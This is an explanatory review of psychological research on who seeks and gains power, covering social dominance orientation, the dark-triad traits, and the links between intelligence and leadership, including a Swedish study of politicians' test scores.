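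In *Changes in Dangerous and Competitive Worldviews During the Coronavirus Epidemic*, Syropoulos, Mah and colleagues surveyed 1,600 Americans during the first year of the pandemic. People came to see the world as more dangerous but not as more competitive, which suggests that the two worldviews can change separately. This fits Duckitt's model, because a virus threatens everybody and does not obviously set one group against another. But the pandemic also brought layoffs and shortages, which one might have expected to make the world seem more competitive.

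### The view from the top

People who benefit from hierarchy find it more attractive. In Ho and colleagues' national samples, men scored .43 points higher than women on a seven-point scale, and white Americans scored .24 points higher than black Americans. Men also scored higher in nearly all of Pratto and colleagues' student samples. In *Domination masculine et identité de genre*, Chatard, Guimond and Désert found the same gap among 711 people in France, Belgium, Switzerland and Tunisia. Some social dominance theorists take this consistency as a sign that men are biologically inclined to seek dominance for their group. Chatard and colleagues disagree, because in all four countries the gap depended on how people thought of themselves as men or women. Biology could still play a part, though, by affecting how people think of themselves.

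The gap in social dominance orientation (SDO) between men and women is larger than the gap between white and black Americans. Self-interest alone would not predict this, since white and black Americans differ enormously in wealth. Personality may add to the sex gap, since tough-minded people of both sexes score higher. Group position also matters more to people who identify with their group. Members of high-status groups who identify strongly with their group tend to be higher in SDO, but this isn't so in low-status groups. In Ho and colleagues' sample of 762 black Americans, those who identified more strongly with their ethnic group scored lower on the domination half of the SDO scale (r = −.21), and in a smaller national sample the correlation was −.28.

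Members of a low-status group may still favour hierarchy if they think their own group could rise to the top. In *Support for Group-Based Inequality Among Members of Low-Status Groups*, Carvalho, Pinto and colleagues put 113 people into artificial groups, gave some groups high status and others low status, and led everyone to think the ranking might change. As they expected, low-status members who felt more competitive towards the other group defended inequality more strongly. *Social Dominance Orientation Boosts Collective Action Among Low-Status Groups* reports that SDO can also make members of such groups more willing to act together for their group.

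Work and education also bring people into high or low positions. Pratto and colleagues asked students which careers they planned. They classed law, policing, politics and business as mainly serving people who are already well placed, and jobs such as social work and counselling as helping the disadvantaged. In the largest sample, students planning careers that help the disadvantaged averaged 2.28 on SDO, those planning careers in fields such as science and sales averaged 2.72, and those heading for law, policing, politics or business averaged 2.88. The order stayed the same when the researchers took sex into account. These students had not yet started work, so the careers could not have shaped their answers.

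People's university courses might lead them to favour hierarchy between groups. French law students are less egalitarian than French students of social science. Dambrun, Guimond and Duarte (2002), in *The Impact of Hierarchy-Enhancing vs. Attenuating Academic Major on Stereotyping*, compared 45 third-year psychology students with 30 students on a course that leads towards higher positions. They attributed the course's effect on stereotyping to what students thought their peers would tolerate. On this account, law students pick up opinions from the people around them.

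But comparing courses can't separate the effect of what students learn from differences in who enrols. Guimond, Dambrun and colleagues (2003) also ran an experiment to address this in *Does social dominance generate prejudice?*. Students whom the researchers placed in a dominant position scored higher on SDO and on prejudice than students without one. Because the researchers decided who got the position, it must have caused at least part of the difference. It is less clear how long the effect lasts, since participants in an experiment hold their position for under an hour, while law students spend years preparing for powerful jobs.

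### A lasting preference or a passing thought?

If a person's SDO score changes with their position, it may not describe the person at all. Schmitt, Branscombe and Kappen (2003) argued this from five studies in *Attitudes toward group-based inequality*. Someone who reads the questionnaire statement that some groups must be kept in their place has to think of particular groups. A white woman is in the privileged group if she thinks of race but not if she thinks of gender, so her answer may depend on which she has in mind. Schmitt and colleagues found that people were more favourable to inequality when their own group was privileged, both in comparisons of existing groups and when the researchers assigned status. They concluded that people have attitudes to particular inequalities but no general attitude to inequality.

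*Why social dominance theory has been falsified* (2003), a commentary on their work, went further and listed six criticisms of the theory. One concerned its prediction of behavioural asymmetry, that people at the bottom of a hierarchy do less for their own group than people at the top, and so help to keep the hierarchy in place. The commentary argues that the evidence has refuted this prediction, and that social identity theory, which starts from people's attachment to their groups, explains their behaviour better.

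Kteily, Ho and Sidanius replied in 2012 that SDO is a general orientation. The main evidence for this view, summarised by Ho and colleagues, is that SDO predicts how people respond to groups and policies that are new to them. For example, some studies divide volunteers into newly created groups, and SDO still predicts how they feel about the other group. In Ho and colleagues' own research, it predicted how people would share out resources between groups on an imaginary new campus of the University of Massachusetts. Nobody could have had an existing attitude to that campus, though people may have thought of real groups while they answered.

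The theory's definition of SDO has also changed, which makes the dispute harder to judge. In 1994 Pratto and colleagues defined SDO as the wish for one's own group to dominate others. Sidanius et al. (2016), in *Social Dominance Theory*, describe it instead as a desire for hierarchy between groups wherever one's own group stands in it. Critics could fairly point out that the early studies tested a different idea. Ho and colleagues adjusted the questionnaire to match the new definition, replacing "other groups" in one statement with "some groups of people". Among the 762 black Americans, the correlation with ethnic identity was −.12 with the older domination items and −.21 with the newer ones. An earlier study had found a positive correlation among black students. If SDO were only a wish for one's own group to win, the people most attached to a disadvantaged group should score higher on the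 new items, but they score lower.

Both sides are probably partly right. A person can have a usual level of SDO that rises when he thinks about a hierarchy that suits him, just as some people are more irritable than others but almost anyone is angrier after an insult. The steady scores over three months don't prove that the usual level comes from within, because the students' sex, ethnic group and university had not changed either.

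The effect of SDO also depends on the situation, and a preference for hierarchy can have little effect until something brings groups to mind. In experiments reported in *Social Dominance Orientation and Group Context in Implicit Group Prejudice*, people briefly saw pronouns such as "us" or "them" before judging whether adjectives were good or bad. High and low scorers on SDO behaved alike at first, but when the researchers made people more aware of the conflict between groups, only the high scorers showed a bias against outsiders.

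### Following the same people for years

If SDO causes prejudice, people whose SDO rises should later become more prejudiced. An ordinary correlation can't show this, because it compares different people. If Anna is always higher in both SDO and prejudice than her brother Ben, her childhood friends or her job might explain both. Newer studies survey the same people every year and compare each person with herself, testing whether Anna's prejudice rises above its usual level after a year in which her SDO was above its usual level. This removes from the comparison any influence on Anna that stays the same throughout, such as her sex or her childhood.

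Some earlier panel studies, not all of which separated the two kinds of difference, gave the theory mixed support. Pehrson, Carvacho and Sibley (2017), in *Group differences in the legitimization of inequality*, followed 3,384 New Zealanders for five years. SDO helped to explain why men held more hostile attitudes to women than women did, but it did not explain sex differences in the belief that women need men's protection, or ethnic differences in beliefs that justify ethnic inequality. Stanley et al. (2017) found that neither half of SDO predicted changes in environmental attitudes over five months, but environmental attitudes predicted changes in SDO. Five months may have been too short to detect an effect of SDO, but the result at least shows that people can adjust their general views to fit particular ones.

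The larger studies that compare people with themselves over time give the theory more support. *Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Predict Annual Increases in Generalized Prejudice* used ten annual surveys of between 23,383 and 47,217 members of an ethnic majority. People's SDO and RWA relative to others changed little from year to year. When a person's SDO or RWA did rise, their generalized prejudice tended to increase afterwards, as did their prejudice against each of three particular minorities.

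*Ideological underpinnings of climate change beliefs* covers 72,910 people from 2009 to 2022. People whose SDO rose were later less likely to believe that climate change is real and that humans cause it. This was true of both men and women, while a rise in RWA had this effect only in men. Stanley and colleagues had looked for this kind of change in a far smaller sample over a shorter period, but did not find it.

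Supporting a party that favours hierarchy may also lead people to favour it more themselves. PsyPost's *Longitudinal study explores how ideological views reinforce political party support* describes a nine-year study of 31,537 New Zealanders, in which people's SDO and RWA affected how much they supported the main left-wing and right-wing parties, and their support for a party affected their ideology in turn.

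These studies rule out stable differences between people as the explanation, but not events that change both attitudes. Losing his job, for example, could make a man both keener on hierarchy and more hostile to immigrants, with the first change appearing in his answers a year before the second. Much of the research comes from New Zealand, a rich and fairly peaceful country, and SDO may work differently where groups are openly fighting. For example, Ho and colleagues found in earlier work that the domination half of SDO better predicted political conservatism in Israel, while the equality half better predicted it in the United States.

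### From attitudes to behaviour

Most research on SDO measures what people say they think or would do, and even panel studies usually measure only intentions. In one that followed 54,561 New Zealanders of European descent over nine years, people whose SDO rose became more willing to join protests on behalf of their own, advantaged group. But about 87 per cent of participants reported little willingness to protest, and that willingness declined over time. SDO may therefore help to predict who joins such a movement but be of little use for predicting its size.

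People's attitudes towards particular groups can also be a better guide than SDO to how they judge those groups. *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* found that, among both police and civilians, SDO predicted a preference for white people and how trustworthy participants thought Arab people were. SDO no longer predicted either after controlling for how much people personally wanted to avoid being prejudiced. A police officer who favours hierarchy in general may still try hard to treat individuals fairly.

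The best evidence about behaviour concerns work. Ho and colleagues report that SDO predicts the jobs people look for and get, the subjects they study and how well they do in them. In a study of supervisors and their subordinates, subordinates with high SDO approved of harsh ways of exerting power more than supervisors with high SDO did, so the people who most accept hierarchy are not always the ones who gain from it at work. But policing, politics and business give people authority over others, and someone may choose one of them because they believe in hierarchy between groups. A person who never wanted to supervise anybody could therefore gain a good deal of power by joining the border guard.

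## Do people with dark-triad traits seek power more, and do they get it?

In 2002 the psychologists Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams gave the name "dark triad" to narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. According to *The Dark Side of High-Fliers*, they had noticed that people high in any of the three tend to promote themselves, deceive others, and be cold and aggressive. The dark triad concerns how people treat other individuals, whatever group those individuals belong to, so it differs from the belief that some groups belong on top. A man who joins the border guard because he holds that belief may be kind to his colleagues and never ask for promotion.

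The Dirty Dozen, a short questionnaire, measures each trait with four statements. Narcissists have a high opinion of themselves, expect special treatment and want admiration ("I tend to want others to admire me"). Machiavellians are cynical about people and use them ("I tend to manipulate others to get my way"). People high in psychopathy are callous and reckless and feel little remorse ("I tend to be callous or insensitive"). In *Better Than Its Reputation?*, a German study of gossip, people rated the statements from 1 to 9, and the averages were 4.50 for narcissism, 3.40 for Machiavellianism and 2.70 for psychopathy. Far more people will admit to wanting admiration than to being callous. The scores also depend on candour, and skilled manipulators have good reason to deny manipulating others.

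### One trait or three?

People who score high on one dark-triad trait tend to score high on the others, and researchers disagree about whether the three are distinct. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) combined 245 samples with 43,907 people and concluded that the traits overlap but differ enough to study separately. *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature* (2017), another meta-analysis, questions that conclusion and describes the usual questionnaires as too simple to capture malevolence.

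The traits also overlap with ordinary personality. *A Meta-Analytic Test of Redundancy and Relative Importance of the Dark Triad* (2015), which draws on 310 samples, estimates that the five broad traits measured by standard personality questionnaires explain 88 per cent of the differences between people in psychopathy but only 42 per cent of those in narcissism.

Newer questionnaires divide each trait into parts, which Mahadevan and Jordan (2025), in *Climbing the Dark Ladder*, line up as follows:

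| Trait | Confident part | Antagonistic part | Self-control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | Admiration (showing off one's qualities) | Rivalry (running others down) | No separate part |
| Machiavellianism | Agency (self-assurance) | Antagonism (cynicism and deceit) | Planfulness (high self-control) |
| Psychopathy | Boldness (fearlessness) | Meanness (callousness and aggression) | Disinhibition (low self-control) |

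Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed in 2018 that a single disposition, which they called D, underlies all dark traits. They defined it as a tendency to put one's own gain first, even at other people's expense, together with beliefs that justify doing so. In this account, two managers who take credit for a junior colleague's work share the same disposition, even if one believes he deserves the credit and the other believes everybody does it. *People with "dark" personality traits see the world as fundamentally meaningless* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on four studies of German-speaking adults in which people high in D also saw the world as less stable. People who see the world this way may find it easier to justify taking what they can.

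Other researchers have described the common core as callousness and manipulation, as low agreeableness, or as low honesty-humility. These descriptions are similar, and all concern the antagonistic column of the table. If they are right, a narcissist's confidence or a psychopath's boldness isn't dark in itself and could help someone gain power without malice.

The distinction between Machiavellianism and psychopathy has attracted the most criticism. In theory, Machiavellians plan and wait, while people high in psychopathy act on impulse. But Mahadevan and Jordan point out that the most common questionnaires, the Mach-IV and the Self-Report Psychopathy Scale, do not separate the two traits well. A typical Mach-IV statement is "It is wise to flatter important people", and an impulsive person can agree with it as readily as a careful one. Many older findings about Machiavellians may therefore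 be about callous people in general.

### Do they want power more?

In questionnaires, people high in dark-triad traits say they want more power. Mahadevan and Jordan review studies which found that these people strongly desire money, fame, leadership and a high position. In *Standing out and not fitting in*, Jonason, Koehn and colleagues asked 207 people about Schwartz's ten values, and those higher in any of the three traits valued power and achievement more.

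Nikolay Petrov, Velvetina Lim, Adrien Fillon and Gilad Feldman have since pooled 38 samples from 34 studies of this kind in a meta-analysis, *Values and the Dark Side*. Hedrih (2026) reports the results in *Dark Triad traits are associated with self-enhancement and openness-to-change values*. People high in any of the traits gave more weight to power, achievement, novelty and independence, and less to other people's welfare, tradition, conformity and security. Narcissism was most strongly linked to power and achievement, and psychopathy to the other groups of values.

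The negative correlation with concern for others was twice as strong for psychopathy and Machiavellianism as for narcissism. Petrov and colleagues suggest that narcissists simply don't care about other people's welfare, whereas people high in the other two traits may be averse to considering it. But a stronger correlation means that concern for others falls more predictably as the trait rises. It doesn't show that anyone is averse rather than indifferent.

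People with dark-triad traits might want power for a different reason than most people do. Lammers and colleagues found that people usually want power to be free from others. But earlier research that Mahadevan and Jordan cite linked the dark triad to valuing excitement more and independence less. If that is right, people high in these traits may care more about influence and thrills than about being left alone. The evidence is thin, though, because the pooled result combines excitement and independence in one group of values.

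Mahadevan and Jordan studied the wish for status, using statements such as "Having the respect of others is essential to me". They surveyed 281 Americans with traditional dark-triad questionnaires and another 310 with newer ones. People who scored higher on each trait wanted respect more, even after the researchers controlled for how much they wanted to be liked. Correlations estimated from the researchers' test statistics were .43 and .45 for narcissism in the two studies, .24 and .28 for psychopathy, and .16 and .48 for Machiavellianism.

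Much of that jump probably comes from the change of questionnaire. The newer one counts confidence as part of Machiavellianism and includes the statement "People look to me to get the job done", which is close to saying that one already has status. Narcissism scales have the same problem. One includes the statement "If I were in charge I could get this country moving again", which people with no interest in power would be unlikely to agree with. Part of the link between the dark triad and the wish for power therefore comes from overlap between the questions used to measure them.

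The results for psychopathy are harder to dismiss in this way, since the traditional scale includes items about things like burglary. But they are more modest, and respect is not the same as control over others. The best evidence for a wish to control people is Suessenbach and colleagues' finding that narcissistic rivalry correlates much more strongly with the dominance motive than with the leadership motive. All of these results come from self-reports, which are almost unrelated to the need for power measured from people's stories.

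### Who becomes a leader, and who leads well?

In *Narcissism and Leadership*, Grijalva, Harms and colleagues (2015) pooled research on how narcissism relates to being seen as a leader or potential leader, and to how well people lead once they are in charge. Across 18 samples with 3,131 people, narcissism correlated weakly with being seen as a leader (.12, or .16 after correcting for unreliable measurement). Its corrected correlation with how well people led was .03, which is close to zero.

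Two-thirds of the 18 samples were undergraduates, and many of the studies put them in group exercises with no appointed leader, so "becoming a leader" here mostly means impressing people in a discussion. The impression also seems to fade, as the correlation was .18 when raters had known the person for less than a week and .09 when they had known them longer, although the margins of error overlap. This fits the finding that people like narcissistic leaders at first but like them less over time.

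Narcissists tend to be extraverted (a corrected correlation of .55), and extraverts tend to emerge as leaders (.33). When Grijalva and colleagues compared equally extraverted people, the more narcissistic were no more likely to emerge as leaders. Assertiveness is arguably part of narcissism, so holding extraversion constant removes some of the trait. But the result does show that narcissists' advantage comes from their extraversion, not their vanity.

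Narcissists tend to think they lead well. Narcissism correlated .29 with leaders' ratings of their own performance, but only .04 with supervisors' ratings and .02 with colleagues' ratings. In six of their samples, totalling 1,713 people, Grijalva and colleagues found signs that moderately narcissistic leaders do best, as supervisors tended to give lower ratings to those at either extreme. The direction was the same in all six samples, but the pattern was clear in only two and never explained more than two per cent of the variation in ratings.

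*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) analysed 92 studies of psychopathy and leadership. Iowa State University (2018) reported that people with psychopathic tendencies were somewhat more likely to become leaders, but that the link was weak and Credé saw no evidence that executive suites are full of psychopaths. They were also slightly less likely to lead well, according to Medical News Today, and Harms expected their subordinates to hate them.

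The weak average hides a difference between the sexes. In an account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers explain that people penalise women for behaviour they accept from men. They also conclude that organisations do nothing effective to keep men with psychopathic tendencies out of leadership. Because people with these tendencies make slightly worse leaders, an effective selection process would produce a clearly negative correlation between the tendencies and becoming a leader, but there was no such correlation among men.

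People high in these traits are not especially good at their jobs either. O'Boyle and colleagues found that people higher in Machiavellianism and psychopathy tended to do worse work. If some of them still rise, they must do it by means other than good work.

### Fourteen years later

Most of this research measures personality and position at about the same time, so it can't rule out that power makes people unpleasant. *People with disagreeable personalities* (Anderson, Sharps and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by starting with people who had not yet begun their careers.

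Between 1999 and 2008, students at three American universities filled in a personality questionnaire. In 2018, researchers contacted them again, and 457 took part in the first study. At least ten years had passed, 14 on average, and the participants were about 38. The researchers studied disagreeableness, the tendency to be quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish. Disagreeableness differs from the dark triad, but low agreeableness is one of the two ordinary traits that *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature* links most closely to it.

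Participants reported how much they influenced important decisions at work and whether they could reward or punish subordinates. They also gave their level in the organisation and its total number of levels, so that someone on the third of six levels counted the same as someone on the second of four. The researchers combined these answers into one score for power.

Students who had been more extraverted had more power years later (standardised coefficient .25), but those who had been more disagreeable had neither more nor less (.05, confidence interval −.04 to .14). Moderately disagreeable people did no better than very disagreeable or very agreeable people. The researchers found no advantage to disagreeableness among men or women, in large or small organisations, or among people who changed jobs often or those who stayed. They also found none in workplaces that participants described as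 harsh, mean and selfish, or in gentler ones.

A second study followed 214 other graduates in the same way and also collected ratings from 540 of their coworkers, mostly peers but also some subordinates and managers. The results were almost identical, with coefficients of .24 for extraversion and .02 for disagreeableness. Participants' ratings of their own power in their department correlated .67 with their coworkers' ratings, which suggests that the self-reports in the first study were reasonably honest.

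Participants and coworkers also rated how often the participant behaved in four ways that, according to different theories, lead to power. The correlations help to explain why disagreeable people had no advantage:

| Behaviour at work | Power | Extraversion as a student | Disagreeableness as a student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimidating others | .21 | .14 | .22 |
| Political behaviour, such as building alliances | .49 | .37 | −.09 |
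| Helping and caring about others | .36 | .21 | −.23 |
| Doing the job well | .45 | .28 | −.11 |

Disagreeable people intimidated others more, and intimidation went with power. But they also helped others less, and helping went with power too. Anderson and colleagues estimated that the first effect was worth +.11 and the second −.16, so they roughly cancelled out. Extraverts, by contrast, did more of everything that went with power. (The two other correlations for disagreeableness, −.09 and −.11, could easily be chance.)

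This explanation is less certain than the main result. The researchers measured behaviour and power in the same survey, partly by asking the same coworkers about both, and people may credit a powerful colleague with alliances and competence because she is powerful. A boss also has more opportunities to help people than a trainee does. The study does provide good evidence that being disagreeable at about 24 gave people no advantage in gaining power.

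In these organisations, disagreeable people reached powerful positions as often as agreeable ones, even though research cited by Anderson and colleagues has linked disagreeable leaders to abuse of staff, corruption and failing firms. This matches the conclusion about psychopathic men. Employers seem to choose people for being confident and sociable, and to pay little attention to whether they are disagreeable.

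Anderson and colleagues suggest that power may have made bosses unpleasant, which would explain why so many seem to be, but their own data give this little support. They also measured personality in 2018, and disagreeableness was no more related to power then than it had been years earlier. If power had made people much nastier, more powerful people should have described themselves as more disagreeable by then, though they may have been unaware of the change or unwilling to admit it. Another possible explanation is that unpleasant bosses are easier to remember than pleasant ones.

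In both studies, neither extraversion nor disagreeableness strengthened the other's effect on power, so a disagreeable extravert should gain about as much power as a friendly one. Similarly, Grijalva and colleagues found that narcissists had no advantage when compared with equally extraverted people. In both cases, influence seems to come from confidence, with antagonism adding nothing on average.

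Nobody seems to have followed Machiavellians in the same way, though in theory they should gain more power than other disagreeable people. Because they plan ahead, they should know when to frighten a colleague and when to do her a favour, and so could get the benefits of intimidation without the drawbacks. Stavrova's finding that cynical employees were less likely to become leaders counts against this, but cynicism is only one part of Machiavellianism.

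### The people at the extremes

Few of the graduates were very disagreeable. In the first study, the average score was 2.25 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of .59, so a score of 4 would be about three standard deviations above the average. If the scores followed a bell curve, one would expect fewer than one of the 457 graduates to score that high. The study therefore compares curt people with considerate ones and provides little evidence about ruthless people.

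It may miss them in other ways too. Only about a third of the people contacted replied, although their personalities were much like those of the people who didn't. All the participants had attended selective American universities. Most people are too young at 38 to run a large company. The first study also left out people who worked for themselves or in organisations with fewer than five employees, and this group might well include people who can't bear having a boss.

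Small correlations can matter more at the extremes than they do on average. If the uncorrected correlation of .12 between narcissism and being seen as a leader held all the way up the scale, someone in the most narcissistic one per cent would be about twice as likely as the average person to be in the one per cent most often seen as leaders. Even so, 98 of every 100 people in that leader group would come from outside the most narcissistic one per cent. It is unknown whether the correlation holds that far up, because few studies include enough extreme scorers to check.

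The few people with dark-triad traits who do gain power can do a lot of harm. In a meta-analysis, Sui (2026) found that all three traits predicted workplace bullying, psychopathy most strongly, though results varied widely between studies. A bully who runs a hospital can make life miserable for thousands of people, far more than a bully with no authority can reach. An average over several hundred graduates doesn't reflect this difference because it gives every person the same weight.

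Anderson has also said that his results do not apply directly to elections, where power works differently (Medical Xpress, 2020). He expects some parallels, since politicians need allies and disagreeable ones may have trouble keeping them. His studies also concern how people gain power, not how they keep it. Having few friends may do much less harm to a ruler who can imprison critics than to the graduates he studied, who had ordinary jobs.

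## Do more intelligent people want more power?

Clever people might want power more than others without getting it more often, or get it without wanting it. Machiavellians, for example, are supposed to gain power by planning ahead, which seems like something clever people would do best, but that skill could help people get power without making them want it. A brilliant chemist may have no wish to run her institute and still end up running it because she manages the budget better than her colleagues.

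The answer depends on what "intelligent" means. If it means the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas of life, powerful people are intelligent by definition. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026) that Stalin would then be the most intelligent person who ever lived. Psychologists avoid this problem by testing reasoning, vocabulary, arithmetic and similar skills, which a person can have without any power.

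### Ability and the wish for power

The largest body of evidence on wanting power is indirect and concerns the dark triad, three traits that go with a stronger wish for power. Michels (2021), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, pooled 143 studies that measured intelligence and at least one of the traits. The average correlation with intelligence was −.075 for psychopathy, .024 for Machiavellianism and .025 for narcissism, and the last two could easily be zero. Earlier, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues had found no consistent link in 48 samples, and no support for what they called the "evil genius" hypothesis, that highly intelligent people tend to be exploitative.

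Most of Michels's data are on psychopathy, covering about 34,000 people, compared with 1,901 for Machiavellianism and 2,634 for narcissism. Most of the psychopathy studies used a checklist applied mainly to offenders. The small negative correlation with intelligence came from the part of psychopathy that covers impulsiveness and crime. The part that covers charm, manipulation and a grand opinion of oneself, which is closer to wanting influence, was unrelated to intelligence.

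A few findings disagree with the pooled results. When Michels combined the individual scores of 966 people from seven studies, psychopathy correlated −.32 with intelligence, although within most of the studies the correlation was only about −.1. Michels suggests that each study may have covered too narrow a range of people to show the full link. Combining the studies could also have mixed in differences between institutions, for example if the men in one prison were both less able and more psychopathic than those in another. Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decisions, found in its own sample of 701 people that those with higher IQs were less narcissistic (r = −.20) and less sadistic (r = −.24), but no more or less Machiavellian. By contrast, Dolan (2018), in *Evil geniuses*, reports a Canadian study with preliminary evidence that Machiavellians have higher fluid intelligence,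 the ability to reason about new problems. The pooled results are better evidence than any of these, though the usual Machiavellianism tests may miss people who scheme patiently.

Social dominance orientation (SDO) seems to be somewhat weaker in more able people. Onraet, Van Hiel and colleagues (2015) pooled studies of cognitive ability and right-wing attitudes and found an average correlation of −.20. If the correlation for SDO were the same, then in a group of 1,000 people, the 200 who most favour hierarchy would include about 11 of the 100 most able and about 31 of the 100 least able. The link with SDO may be weaker than this, because the average also covers other attitudes, and ability is only weakly related to economic opinions, such as views on redistribution, which correlate with SDO.

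People who were worse at understanding and managing emotions also tended to score higher on both SDO and right-wing authoritarianism, according to *The relationship between emotional abilities and right-wing attitudes* (2023), a post on Edzard Ernst's blog. PsyPost's *Adolescents with authoritarian leanings exhibit weaker cognitive ability and emotional intelligence* describes a study of teenagers in which cognitive ability and emotional intelligence were both related to ideological attitudes, though the strength of the links varied. SDO is largely separate from the wish to be in charge, so these results are weak evidence about who wants power personally.

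There seem to be no good data on whether people with a high need for power (nPower) are more or less intelligent. A study of this would have to correct for the longer stories that fluent writers produce. There also seem to be no pooled figures on how intelligence relates to the wish to dominate or to lead. The experiments in which people paid for control over a stranger's earnings were not designed to compare more and less able players.

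The nearest substitute is research on personality in general. Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues (2022), in *Personality and Intelligence*, pooled results from 162,636 people to relate intelligence to the narrower traits and individual questions in the main personality questionnaires. Some of these questionnaires measure assertiveness, but people may speak up readily without wanting to be in charge, or badly want to be in charge and still be quiet. Michels also cites research in which honesty-humility, the tendency not to exploit others to get ahead, was unrelated to cognitive ability.

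Dark triad scores are a poor substitute for this missing evidence, because most people who want power want it for ordinary reasons, such as independence. An intelligent person might want independence more than average, perhaps because she finds it harder to take orders she thinks are foolish, and still score low on every dark trait.

### Twenty in a hundred

Suppose 1,000 people take an intelligence test and a perfect test of how much they want power. If intelligence and the desire for power were unrelated, each tenth of the group, ranked by intelligence, would contain about 20 of the 200 people who want power most. With a correlation of .025, the figure for narcissism, the most intelligent tenth would contain about 21 of them and the least intelligent tenth about 19. With a correlation of −.075, the figure for psychopathy, the numbers would be about 16 and 24.

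If the wish for power is as weakly related to ability as narcissism is, about 20 of the 100 ablest people would be eager for power, the same share as among people of average ability. Equal shares are roughly what one would expect if, as the AI researcher Yann LeCun claims, the drive to dominate has nothing to do with intelligence. The other 80 would not be eager, so anyone who works at a university could easily know dozens of brilliant people with no interest in running anything.

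The people who reach the top may give a different impression. If an organisation promoted only people who were both ambitious and in the ablest tenth, a visitor who met only its directors might conclude that intelligence and ambition go together in people generally.

### Ability and reaching the top

More intelligent people do get power more often. *Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) pooled 151 samples and found a correlation of .21 between intelligence and leadership, or .27 after correcting for range restriction. The correction is needed because many studies include only people who have already been selected in some way, such as managers or students. Few of them have low intelligence scores, which makes the correlation smaller than it is in the whole population. At a correlation of .27, about 35 of the 100 most intelligent people in a group of 1,000 would be in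 the top fifth for leadership, compared with about 9 of the 100 least intelligent.

Part of the link between intelligence and leadership may come from seeming clever. Leadership was more closely related to how intelligent other people thought someone was than to scores on written tests. People who seem clever may get chosen as leaders, or people may assume that anyone in charge is clever. Michels observes that narcissists overstate their intelligence more than others do and are eager to look intelligent, which might help explain why they do well in groups of strangers despite ordinary test scores.

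Sweden provides much better evidence on politicians. For decades almost all Swedish men took two days of military tests at 18 or 19, including a written test of reasoning and verbal, numerical, spatial and technical skills. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked these scores to records of everyone who ran for municipal or national office between 1982 and 2010. The men took the tests before their careers began, so political success could not have raised their scores. They were also never told their exact results, so it is unlikely that a high score encouraged anyone to run.

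The scores run from 1 to 9, with 5 covering the middle fifth of men. The average was 5.1 in the population, 5.6 among candidates who were not elected, 6.0 among elected councillors, 6.4 among mayors and 6.7 among members of parliament. The average member of parliament scored higher than about four in five men. Average scores do not rise exactly with power, though, since Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament.

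A high score might simply reflect a privileged family with the right connections. To check, Dal Bó and colleagues compared politicians with their own siblings. On the cognitive test, elected politicians' lead over their siblings was 70 per cent of their lead over the population, so most of their advantage was not shared by their siblings. The siblings scored a little above average, as the siblings of able people tend to, so this is no sign of favouritism. The politicians' fathers had earned about as much as other men of their generation, though the fathers of members of parliament had earned modestly more.

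Comparing politicians with other professions shows that ability matters less for political power than these figures suggest. The men's scores in 2011 are shown below. The leadership score is a psychologist's rating of social maturity, energy, initiative and emotional stability, based on an interview. Only men who scored at least 5 on the cognitive test received one.

| Men in 2011 | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
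|---|---|---|
| Candidates not elected to a council | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

Doctors scored clearly above every other group on the cognitive test, one point higher than members of parliament. Academic economists outscored the heads of large companies on it but had much lower leadership scores. Above a certain level of intelligence, whether people end up in power seems to depend more on temperament and choice of career than on how clever they are.

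The Swedish study also provides weak evidence on whether more intelligent people want power more. People who stood for a council but failed to win a seat scored half a point, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, above the population average. Economists had expected the opposite, because able people can earn more elsewhere. Most councillors are paid only for the time they spend in meetings, and even in parties with almost no chance of winning a full-time post, politicians were considerably brighter than their neighbours. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that strong intrinsic motives draw people into politics. But these motives may not be a wish for power. Swedish research they cite suggests people go into politics because they care about policy or enjoy the company of others who do.

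Political parties also choose whom to put forward. They tended to place abler candidates higher on their lists, and this was clearer where elections were close. Some of the gap in ability between candidates and the population may therefore reflect whom parties recruit rather than who wants to stand. Birth order also affects political careers. Oskarsson, Dawes and colleagues (2021), in *Big Brother Sees You, but Does He Rule You?*, found that this effect was almost as large after they controlled for cognitive ability and leadership skills.

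A study of 379 middle managers by John Antonakis and colleagues found evidence that too much intelligence can make leaders less effective (reported in Fradera, 2017). The managers were mostly in Europe, and their average IQ was 111, higher than about three-quarters of the population. One possible reason for the finding is that staff find a very clever manager harder to follow. The study looked at how well existing managers led, so it doesn't show whether very clever people are less likely to become leaders.

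Patel argues that power depends mostly on having the authority and trust to get many people to work together, and much less on scheming. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate. The Swedish results fit this view fairly well, since a party has to trust a candidate before it puts him at the top of its list. They also suggest that ability helps people earn that trust.

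### Beyond the human range

The tests in these studies cover too narrow a range to show whether the wish for power rises or falls among the most intelligent people. The top 4 per cent of men get a 9, the highest score on the Swedish test, so a good engineer and the best mathematician in the country could get the same score.

Even a better test would have the same main limit, that no person is far more capable than everyone else. The cleverest person alive has one body, needs sleep and cannot do much without other people's help. If she tried to seize control, many people almost as able as she is could combine against her, as hunter-gatherers do against a bully. Trying to dominate others is therefore a poor bet even for very clever people, and this alone could explain why they are no more interested in it than anyone else. People with little chance of high status may come to want it less, as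 Anderson and colleagues suggest, so a much better chance of getting power might make them want it more.

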